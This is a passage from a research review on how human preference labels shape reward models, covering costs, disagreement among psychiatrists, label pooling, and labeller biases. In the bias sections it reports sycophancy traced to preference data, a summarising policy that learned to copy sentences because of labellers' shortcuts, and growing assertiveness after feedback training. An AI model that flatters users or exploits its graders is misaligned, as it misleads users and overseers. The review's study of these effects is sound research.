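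Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% chose the machine's. The quiz-takers were self-selected, but their preference matches that of the general readers, which suggests that the general readers were not an unusual sample.

A story model trained on expert choices might therefore please experts and disappoint most of its readers. This objection is much weaker in medicine, because the right dose is better for a patient even if they prefer the wrong one. Fiction has no such outside standard, so developers have to decide whom the stories are for. Even so, people's preferences between two short passages may not reliably show what they enjoy at length, because a phrase that seems charming once could become tiresome over a whole novel.

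The two groups' tastes overlap in part. Training a model on an author's books, without any preference labels, made both groups choose its writing more often. At a median cost of $81 per author, giving the model good examples to imitate was a cheap way to please both groups, at least for short passages in a known style.

### When is an expert label worth its price?

Experts cost more, so a fair comparison would give each group the same budget rather than the same number of labels. Trained writers in the reader study earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 each, including a short written explanation for each one. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a comparison costs $1.30 when a crowd worker makes it and one or two cents when language models write the texts and choose between them.

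| Who chooses | Cost per comparison | Comparisons for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writer | $7.50 | 133 |
| Crowd worker | $1.30 | 769 |
| Language model | $0.01–0.02 | about 50,000–100,000 |

If ordinary labellers differ from experts only in making more random errors, their cheaper labels are better value. In the simple model that fitted the 2020 summaries, one researcher is right 84% of the time, while a majority of five labellers would be right 96% of the time. At these prices, five crowd labels cost less than one label from a trained writer. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labellers who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and that dropping low-confidence labels made it worse.

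The calculation changes if ordinary labellers are biased relative to the standard the developer wants. General readers chose prompted machine prose 57% of the time, while trained writers chose it 27% of the time. If the aim is to write what trained writers would admire, 133 labels from trained writers would move the reward towards that aim, while 769 from general readers would move it away.

Few experiments have compared sources of labels at equal cost. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and machine labels this way by training three small language models with DPO. Most of the benefit of machine-made data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and human data never did better at the same cost. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best result from machine-made data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

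This experiment used the summary labels that Stiennon and colleagues had carefully collected. Training on a small number of them made one model worse. It beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training and 20% after 230 comparisons, and it returned to its starting level only at about 6,000. A few hundred good labels may therefore be too few to train a language model directly, even though 1,000 edited paragraphs were enough to train a useful reward model for ranking drafts.

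But a language model did the grading, and it may give higher grades to text that other language models write and choose. It agreed with two of the authors about as often as they agreed with each other, but on only 50 comparisons per task. The machine-made data also contained different texts from the human data, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the labels. None of the human data came from professionals chosen for their taste.

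In work on larger reward models, the quality of labels has mattered more than their quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. When people and language models checked the comparisons, 290,000 were enough for a small reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which was almost nine times its size. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part, at $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. They were not specialists, so this improvement came more from care than from expertise.

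*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already judge better than non-experts in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. It also recommends that labels reflect the preferences of the model's intended audience. These two criteria are reasonably compatible for a medical assistant, but they could call for different labellers for popular fiction.

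A direct test would train one reward model on experts' choices and another on ordinary labellers' choices between the same texts. The MultiPref dataset, described in *ResponseRank* (2025), is suitable because two people with graduate degrees in the relevant subject and two crowd workers judged every comparison. The *ResponseRank* experiments mixed the two groups, drawing one of the four labels at random for training and scoring the results against the majority vote. Training on each group's labels separately, then asking new experts and new readers to judge the resulting text, would show whether and how much expert labels improve the text for each audience.

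## When experts disagree, whose judgement does the reward carry?

A developer who can afford experts must still choose which ones to follow. A reward model gives each text a single score, so when experts apply different standards, the score may match the judgement of only some experts, or of none. The most detailed evidence that experts apply different standards comes from psychiatry.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

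In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate language models' replies to messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote the messages, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly each message described them. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 replies each. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and discussing practice examples, then worked alone without knowing which model had written which reply. Each rated all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

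The researchers measured agreement with two statistics. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + leftover variance)

An ICC of 1 means a rating depends only on the reply, and an ICC of 0 means the rating carries no information about the reply. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or more are good.

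Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters differ on the same reply with how much they would differ if someone shuffled the ratings among the replies:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1 and chance gives 0. Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

The table gives both statistics for single ratings, along with each psychiatrist's average rating.

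| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
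| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight ICCs are poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the best of them, for active listening, only to 0.56.

A difference in strictness could produce the negative alphas even if the psychiatrists weren't contradicting one another. If one psychiatrist gave every reply a 2 and another gave every reply a 4, they would differ on every reply. Two ratings drawn at random from all their ratings would differ only half the time, so alpha would be 1 − 1/0.5 = −1.

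Something similar happened with boundaries, the factor for how clearly a reply states what a chatbot can't do. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Of the 170 replies that A rated 4, C rated 163 a 2. The ICC for this factor is slightly above zero, so the two statistics together suggest that the psychiatrists' orderings of the replies were nearly unrelated rather than opposite.

The ICCs for harm may also be low because few of the replies were dangerous. On average, the psychiatrists rated harm above 4 out of 5, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. The ICC could then be low even if they would all have recognised a dangerous reply.

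Disagreement also varied with the subject. For each kind of risk, Jafari and colleagues calculated how far ratings typically lay from the average rating for the same reply. This distance was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461, the lowest, for replies that might punish behaviour linked to ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about 0.14 points. They write that suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, although in their table the figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602.

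### Three ideas of a good reply

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed replies that avoided harm, even if they did little good. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe reply could still fail by being "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat".

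Expert C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. A chatbot can't know how isolated someone is or whom they could turn to, so C gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pretend to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but legitimate clinical philosophies. The interviews make this plausible, but the rubric may have caused part of the dispute over boundaries. It defines a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as a reply that clearly states its role. No level on the scale fits a reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep, so A and C may have made different choices about how to score one.

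In the main text, the researchers interpret C's high harm ratings to mean that C saw the most danger, but their rubric gives high scores to safe replies. Either C found the replies safer than the other two psychiatrists did, while also finding them less empathetic, or C read the scale backwards.

Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so we can't tell whether the ratings reflect the outlook or that person's habits. All three trained in the United States. They judged single replies to invented messages, without the rest of a conversation or anything a clinician would learn by meeting the person. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so we don't know how often they would have rated the same reply differently a second time. They explained their ratings afterwards, so their explanations may not describe how they decided.

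Experts other than these three have also shown low agreement. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was, and the ICC for a single rating was 0.31.

### What happens when the labels are pooled?

Jafari and colleagues collected ratings rather than comparisons, and they didn't train a reward model. Some of the disagreement they measured would disappear in comparisons, because a psychiatrist who rates every reply a point lower than a colleague does can still prefer the same reply. A reward model trained on comparisons would be affected only by disagreements about which reply is better.

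Suppose two replies are identical except that one includes a reminder that it comes from an AI. One psychiatrist thinks the reminder makes the reply 2 points better, and another thinks it drives people away and makes the reply 2 points worse. (The conflict in the study was milder, since A merely didn't require a reminder.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first psychiatrist picks the reply with the reminder 88% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time.

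If the two psychiatrists label equally often, replies with the reminder win half of the pooled comparisons. The fitted difference in reward is log(0.5/0.5), or 0, so the reward model gives the reminder no weight, even though both psychiatrists care about it. The scores then depend on other features. If both psychiatrists slightly prefer longer replies, the longer one will score higher with or without a reminder. The pooled labels would look the same if both psychiatrists had tossed coins, so nobody could tell from these labels alone that they disagreed.

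Now suppose the psychiatrist who likes reminders supplies three quarters of the labels. The reminder wins 69% of the comparisons, and its reward is log(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8. The reward favors one side of a clinical dispute because that psychiatrist had more time to label, and training a policy on the reward can enlarge the reminder's margin. If developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training, the outnumbered psychiatrist may have almost no influence.

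More psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still be an average of different standards. If the new psychiatrists varied as much as these three, the average of about 16 of them would reach an ICC of 0.60 on boundaries.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. If people differ only through random errors of the same kind for every text, this ranking usually matches a ranking by average benefit to everyone. The two rankings can differ when a few people care much more than the rest.

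Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while 20% gain 10 points. The average benefit of mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points. But a response that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons, so its reward is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and training would discourage the chatbot from mentioning the grant.

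A choice between two replies doesn't record how strongly the labeller prefers one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. A psychiatrist who wants one reply to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when the other reply is worse.

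### Contested pairs can look like clear wins

In real preference data, a contested pair rarely differs in just one feature, and a reward model may score it as confidently as a pair on which everyone agrees. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets that kept each labeller's answer: MultiPref, with four labellers per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. After leaving out pairs on which labellers had only slight preferences or none, they found that labellers disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

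The researchers read samples of these pairs to work out why. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% |

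Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's preferences rather than from mistakes. However, they inferred the causes without asking the labellers, and they agreed only moderately with each other on what the causes were, with alphas of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Errors in the replies can also be hard to spot, so some of the disagreements they attribute to preferences may be noise.

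The researchers then trained reward models and measured the gap between the two replies' scores. In one test on HelpSteer2, the gap averaged 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 points when most labellers called the pair a tie. When labellers strongly preferred opposite replies, it averaged 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreed wins than to the gap for ties. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained on every individual label instead of a combined one.

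This differs from the reminder example, where a dispute produced a difference of zero, because a reward model has to score pairs that nobody has labelled. It scores them using features that usually win, such as more detail, and has no separate way to represent that a particular pair would divide people.

### What is the labeller there to do?

How developers should treat a dispute between labellers depends on why they asked for the labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a labeller may have: extending the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time to consider, giving evidence about a fact, or holding authority as a representative of the public. In the second role, the fact may be about what a community believes or values, which changes how developers should collect the labels.

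| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designer's judgement | People who judge as the designer would | Compare with the designer's own labels | Majority vote, which the designer can overrule |
| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Measure agreement | Majority vote |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Avoid tests of agreement | Keep the proportions |
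| Hold authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Avoid tests of agreement, with the designer or each other | A rule that people can accept as fair |

If the psychiatrists are extending the designer's judgement, the dispute over disclaimers is easy to settle. The company decides whether its chatbot must say that it is an AI, writes the rule down and recruits people who will apply it. C's 332 low scores are then correct or mistaken under that rule. Coyne puts the 2019 continuation study, whose researchers defined the target styles themselves, in this category. But a company that uses psychiatrists this way can't also claim that independent experts chose its policy. Coyne warns that such a claim would make the labellers appear responsible instead of the company.

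Developers can treat the psychiatrists as sources of evidence only on a question that has a correct answer, such as whether a reminder makes someone in distress more likely to call a doctor or more likely to close the chat. For that question, they would recruit people who know how such patients behave, and a trial could show that A or C was wrong.

A majority vote would help only if each psychiatrist were right more than half the time. If three psychiatrists were each right 40% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 35% of the time.

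Three psychiatrists don't hold authority in Coyne's sense, because their qualifications don't make them representatives of the public. A developer who wanted that kind of authority would need a random or representative panel, and couldn't remove C for disagreeing with the others. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened out labellers who disagreed with the designers. That makes sense when labellers are meant to extend a designer's judgement, but it would make a panel less representative.

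Coyne argues that labels can't serve as evidence when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question. The designer must then decide or give the decision to representatives. The dispute over disclaimers seems to be partly about how reminders affect people, which is a question of fact, and partly about how many lonely users a chatbot may put off to protect others from relying on it too much, which is a question of values.

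Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting labels for each in the way that suits it. This takes more computation, and someone still has to decide how much each resulting reward should count. Separating the questions might also remove some apparent disagreement. The InstructGPT labellers had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this instruction doesn't specify whether to apply the company's standards, their own or the community's. Two labellers could therefore disagree only because they were applying different standards.

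### One consensus reward or several?

The strongest argument for a single consensus reward is that a chatbot has to act one way in any given reply, such as including the reminder or leaving it out. Users and regulators can also hold a company to a rule more easily than to a range of opinions, and a shared rule lets developers pool everyone's labels so that random errors cancel.

Clinicians can agree even on suicide, where the three psychiatrists disagreed so much. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and language models playing users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their alpha was 0.77. They filled in a form with 30 specific items instead of giving scores on broad scales. The rubric had also settled the dispute over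 disclaimers in advance, by classing the lack of any reminder that the chatbot is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm.

The high alpha shows that clinicians can apply the same rule, but they might not have chosen that rule themselves. All six worked for the same company, Spring Health, and received intensive training and feedback between batches, so agreement might be lower elsewhere. Even so, in the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it potentially very harmful.

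The main drawback of consensus is that the people who write the rubric settle disputes before anyone labels a reply, so the labels don't record those disputes. Jafari and colleagues argue that longer calibration would have measured conformity rather than independent judgement. This objection is serious if the labels are supposed to be independent evidence, but much weaker if labellers are there to apply the designer's rule, because the designer then wants conformity.

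Developers can weigh a disagreement between experts only if they can see it. Jafari and colleagues recommend recording each expert's outlook alongside the ratings and treating strong disagreement as a signal for human review or more cautious behaviour. Developers could also train a separate reward for each outlook, so that a crisis line could choose the one that best suits its callers. The choice would be harder for a general chatbot, because its developers can't know in advance whether the next user will be in crisis or just curious.

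Separate rewards also leave fewer labels for each one, and one expert's standard can be hard to learn. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make an 8-billion-parameter language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. Before adaptation, the model exactly matched one expert's score 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. Even with the best of three methods for each expert, it matched only 23% to 46% of the time, depending on the expert. Predicting an exact score is harder than picking the better of two texts, so a reward model trained on comparisons might do better.

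Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their professional background didn't help much either. In Lin and colleagues' study, it lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. The outlook a psychiatrist declares before labelling may therefore be a poor guide to their judgements. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have changed their minds, since only 37.5% of scores stayed the same when experts rated proposals again three months later.

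The model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because innovativeness depends more on values and outside knowledge. That explanation is incomplete, because judging market size also takes outside knowledge and the model matched 34% of those scores.

Another option is to train one reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each text. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and the other half recorded which was less harmful. They gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of the pairs.

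With a distribution, developers can score each reply cautiously by using a value near the bottom of its predicted range. On jailbreaks, the best cautious version scored the harmful reply higher 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Using the average of the same distribution raised the jailbreak figure to 32%, so the improvement came from scoring cautiously.

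Distributional reward models are less good at identifying which pairs people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues measured how well reward models could distinguish strongly contested pairs from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that gave a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, and their best distributional model got 0.65. A system that used even that model to choose pairs for human review would miss many disputes and flag many pairs on which people agree.

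Caution also works better for some disputes than for others. A harmful answer to a jailbreak has a lower worst score than a refusal, so a cautious reward ranks the refusal higher. In the reminder example, each version of the reply might get +1 from one psychiatrist and −1 from the other. Both versions then have the same worst score, so they rank equally. A third reply that both psychiatrists rated −0.2 would rank above them, even though its average score is lower.

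## Which human biases get into the labels?

Developers can see where experts disagree if they keep each expert's labels. A bias that the experts share doesn't show up as disagreement, so to find it researchers need an outside check, such as a count of factual errors, or an experiment that changes only the suspected cause, like the one that confirmed the dialect bias in toxicity labels.

Whether hiring experts would reduce a bias also depends on its cause. Experts may be less likely to fall for confident nonsense, but hiring them doesn't solve a shortage of time for labelling.

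### Shortcuts under time pressure

For their 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human labels for summaries of Reddit posts and another 60,000 for summaries of news articles. The labellers took a shortcut and favoured summaries that copied whole sentences, so the policy learned to copy.

The table compares this copying policy with other sources of summaries. The researchers themselves judged accuracy on 30 texts from each collection, counting a summary as accurate if the original supported every statement in it. The last two columns show how often a majority of three labellers preferred the copying policy's summary.

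| Source of summary | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Copying policy won, Reddit | Copying policy won, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying policy | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | – | – |
| GPT-2 before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 97% | 80% |
| The same, then trained on labellers' choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 80% | 74% |
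| People | not reported | not reported | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | not reported | not reported | 45% | 40% |

Copying kept the summaries accurate, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly, so labellers who cared about accuracy had good reason to choose the copies. GPT-2 also copied occasionally before fine-tuning and was accurate when it did, so rewarding accuracy would have reinforced copying.

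But this doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copies to summaries that people had written. The first three sentences of a text beat the human summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% of the time on news. They also did slightly better than the trained policy, which had learned to skip opening words such as "hi" or "so". The policy began with the post's first three words in 28% of its Reddit summaries, but in only 0.2% of those for posts that opened with such a word. Labellers seem to have given it little credit for skipping them.

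If labellers took a shortcut, that would explain it, since checking a paraphrase means reading up to 500 tokens closely. But Ziegler and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the results rather than from watching labellers work.

Another possible explanation is that some human summaries contained information that wasn't in the original text, and the instructions told labellers to mark such summaries down. People who summarise their own Reddit posts can mention things that the posts leave out, and the researchers reported no accuracy check on these summaries. The researchers also didn't publish their own choices between the copied and human-written versions. They often labelled outputs themselves to check progress, but they felt uneasy about reporting the results and reported only the accuracy counts.

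The study didn't test whether professional editors would take the same shortcut, but an editor who had to label as quickly would have the same reason to hurry.

### Text that sounds right

Even labellers with plenty of time can't check everything, so they may rely on features that usually accompany good text, such as a confident tone or a lot of detail. This biases the labels when bad text has those features too.

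Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write text that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An assertive tone distorted people's judgements of how many factual errors a text contained, so asking labellers to mark errors instead of choosing a favourite doesn't by itself avoid this bias. Overall preference scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

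A text can also appeal to labellers by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe, even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for its source in comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make a model more helpful. The researchers described each pair of replies by 23 features and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply labellers preferred. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances.

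This result doesn't prove that the labels were biased, because users are often right. If a user says that antibiotics don't cure colds, a labeller is correct to choose a reply that agrees.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded whether each user's claim was valid. In three collections of preference data, including Anthropic's, the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree also varied with the subject, the user's openness to other views and how developers had collected the labels. The evidence therefore fits a bias towards agreement in particular contexts better than a general preference for flattery.

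The variation may depend partly on whose beliefs the reply supports. In Anthropic's data, people usually chose between replies to their own messages, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with the labeller. A labeller who reads somebody else's conversation has less reason to like a reply for agreeing with the user.

Experiments also suggest that users prefer replies that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality. They also trusted sycophantic models more, were more willing to use them again, and rated them as less biased. If labellers mistake agreement with their own views for impartiality, telling them to penalise bias may do little good.

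A preference for longer texts is harder to interpret, because a longer story may also be better developed. In the creative-writing benchmark described earlier, the preferred English texts were about 70% longer than the others. Labellers may also show typicality bias, favouring text because it is familiar and easy to predict.

Experts seem to resist some kinds of surface appeal. In the earlier comparison of literary passages, trained writers usually rejected prose from a prompted model, while general readers slightly preferred it. But that result concerns style, and a writer who notices a cliché may still miss a confident factual error. On their own subject, experts could be more prone than general readers to favor text that agrees with them, because they are more likely to hold firm views about it.

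### Choices without a settled opinion

Labellers have to answer even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labels often don't record a genuine preference, and explain why using sixty years of research into surveys and decisions.

People sometimes answer questions they have no view on, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question in surveys taken at different times.

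People also form preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind (constructed preferences). For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. They may also choose A over B and then give B a higher score, so comparisons and ratings of the same texts can produce different winners.

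Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person rated identical replies at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary response to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. This classification depends on their reading of the replies, since they couldn't observe what people were thinking. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in labels generally.

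The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 100 crowd workers each rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They included many borderline requests because they wanted to study disagreement.

Some requests asked for much the same thing in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that they considered equivalent.

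| Subject of both requests | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Workers whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Large score changes were about equally common for the app and reactor requests. For the app, some workers scored the first wording higher and others the second, so the changes nearly cancelled out, as noise does. But for the reactor, the average score fell by 15 points with the second wording, which looks more like bias.

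The drop may not be entirely a mistake. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the second reactor request mentioned maximising power output. A worker could reasonably think that request sounded less like an attempt to cause an accident.

The paper's most striking claim also comes from PluriHarms. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each worker and theme:

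inconsistency = variance of the worker's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that worker's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the worker's scores varied as much within a theme as they did overall. The more consistent half of the workers gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the rest. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five workers and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm.

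According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of workers instead of from everyone, and 11 (7.3%) changed when panels were drawn only from the less consistent half. These percentages add up to 18.6%, so the published figure appears to combine both tests, although only the first removed the less consistent workers.

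The ratio is also a doubtful measure of whether someone has a settled opinion, because it compares scores for different requests. Suppose a theme contains six requests about self-harm, three for ways to keep someone safe and three for methods. One worker gives all six a harm score of 90, while another gives the safety requests 20 and the rest 90. The second worker's scores vary more within the theme and have a lower average, but that worker may have read the requests more carefully. Careful reading could explain some of the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores.

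The experiment doesn't show the effect on a trained model. The workers judged requests rather than replies or continuations, and nobody trained a reward model on the filtered labels. Verdicts also change more easily on borderline requests than on an ordinary mix of requests.

One objection to the broader argument is that inconsistent choices can still carry information. If a labeller chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but argue that it doesn't apply when people have no preference or respond to wording and order. Repeating questions won't reveal that one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

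Experts can lack stable opinions too. The business experts in the study described earlier changed most of their scores when they rated the same proposals again. A psychiatrist may have firm views about treatment but never have considered how often a chatbot should remind someone that it is an AI.

### Strain and working conditions

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, or 7% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Workers who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher scores, while more educated, male or liberal workers tended to give lower ones. Unlike these fairly stable traits, a labeller's mood and attention can change during a single shift.

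Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that sustained strain pushes labellers' choices in a consistent direction. They offer five predictions and an audit design, but no data from people who label preferences.

One prediction is that labellers under emotional strain will favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. It assumes that people judge a text partly by how it makes them feel, and that distress makes people seek comfort. If so, a labeller who has spent hours reading about abuse might choose a comforting reply over one that quickly directs the user to a doctor.

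If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ in those labels, the overall probability changes by f × δ. In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points, so a comforting reply that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%.

Labellers who share an employer, a schedule and a supply of distressing text may also change together. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information this costs:

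effective number of labellers = N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of labellers, n is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of a group. With 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of labellers is about 48. The correlation doesn't enlarge the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. These numbers are illustrative, and the correlation among preference labellers is unknown.

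The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers have viewed large volumes of violent and abusive material with little psychological support. Some moderators may also label preferences, and preference tasks can include messages about suicide or violence. Public sources don't show how often either happens.

The predicted direction of the bias is even less certain than the strain, because an exhausted labeller might grow impatient with sympathetic language and prefer a short, practical answer.

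A company with detailed labelling records could test this hypothesis by checking whether labellers favour validation more as they see more distressing text, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. An increase would support the hypothesis, while stable choices would count against it.

Outside researchers can only look for traces in finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained labels to make a model unusually validating about grief or loneliness but not about neutral subjects. They assume that general training for warmth would affect all subjects. But a company might deliberately train its model to be warmer when users are grieving, so researchers couldn't identify the cause from this pattern.

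Experts could also be affected. Clinical training may have helped the psychiatrists in the earlier study cope with the material, but the study didn't measure whether their standards changed over the 360 replies.

### Seeing the machine's answer

Some developers and researchers save effort by having a language model suggest labels for people to review. Reviewers can reject a suggestion, but seeing it may still influence their decision, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

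*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether a language model's suggestions change how people label text, using 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers tagged themes in 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five workers tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help, while others saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested.

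When workers did not see GPT-4's suggested tags, the majority chose 40% of them. When workers saw the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, whether or not workers knew that the tags came from an AI. Workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they reported more confidence in their answers.

The suggestions changed what the labels appeared to show about the conversations. For example, the tag for basing vaccination decisions on data applied to four quotations without suggestions and 19 with them.

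The workers also agreed more often when the software highlighted GPT-4's tags for them. All five agreed on 38% of the tags, compared with 8% without suggestions. A developer who used agreement as a measure of quality would think the labels had improved. GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when the researchers graded it against labels it had influenced. Its average F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

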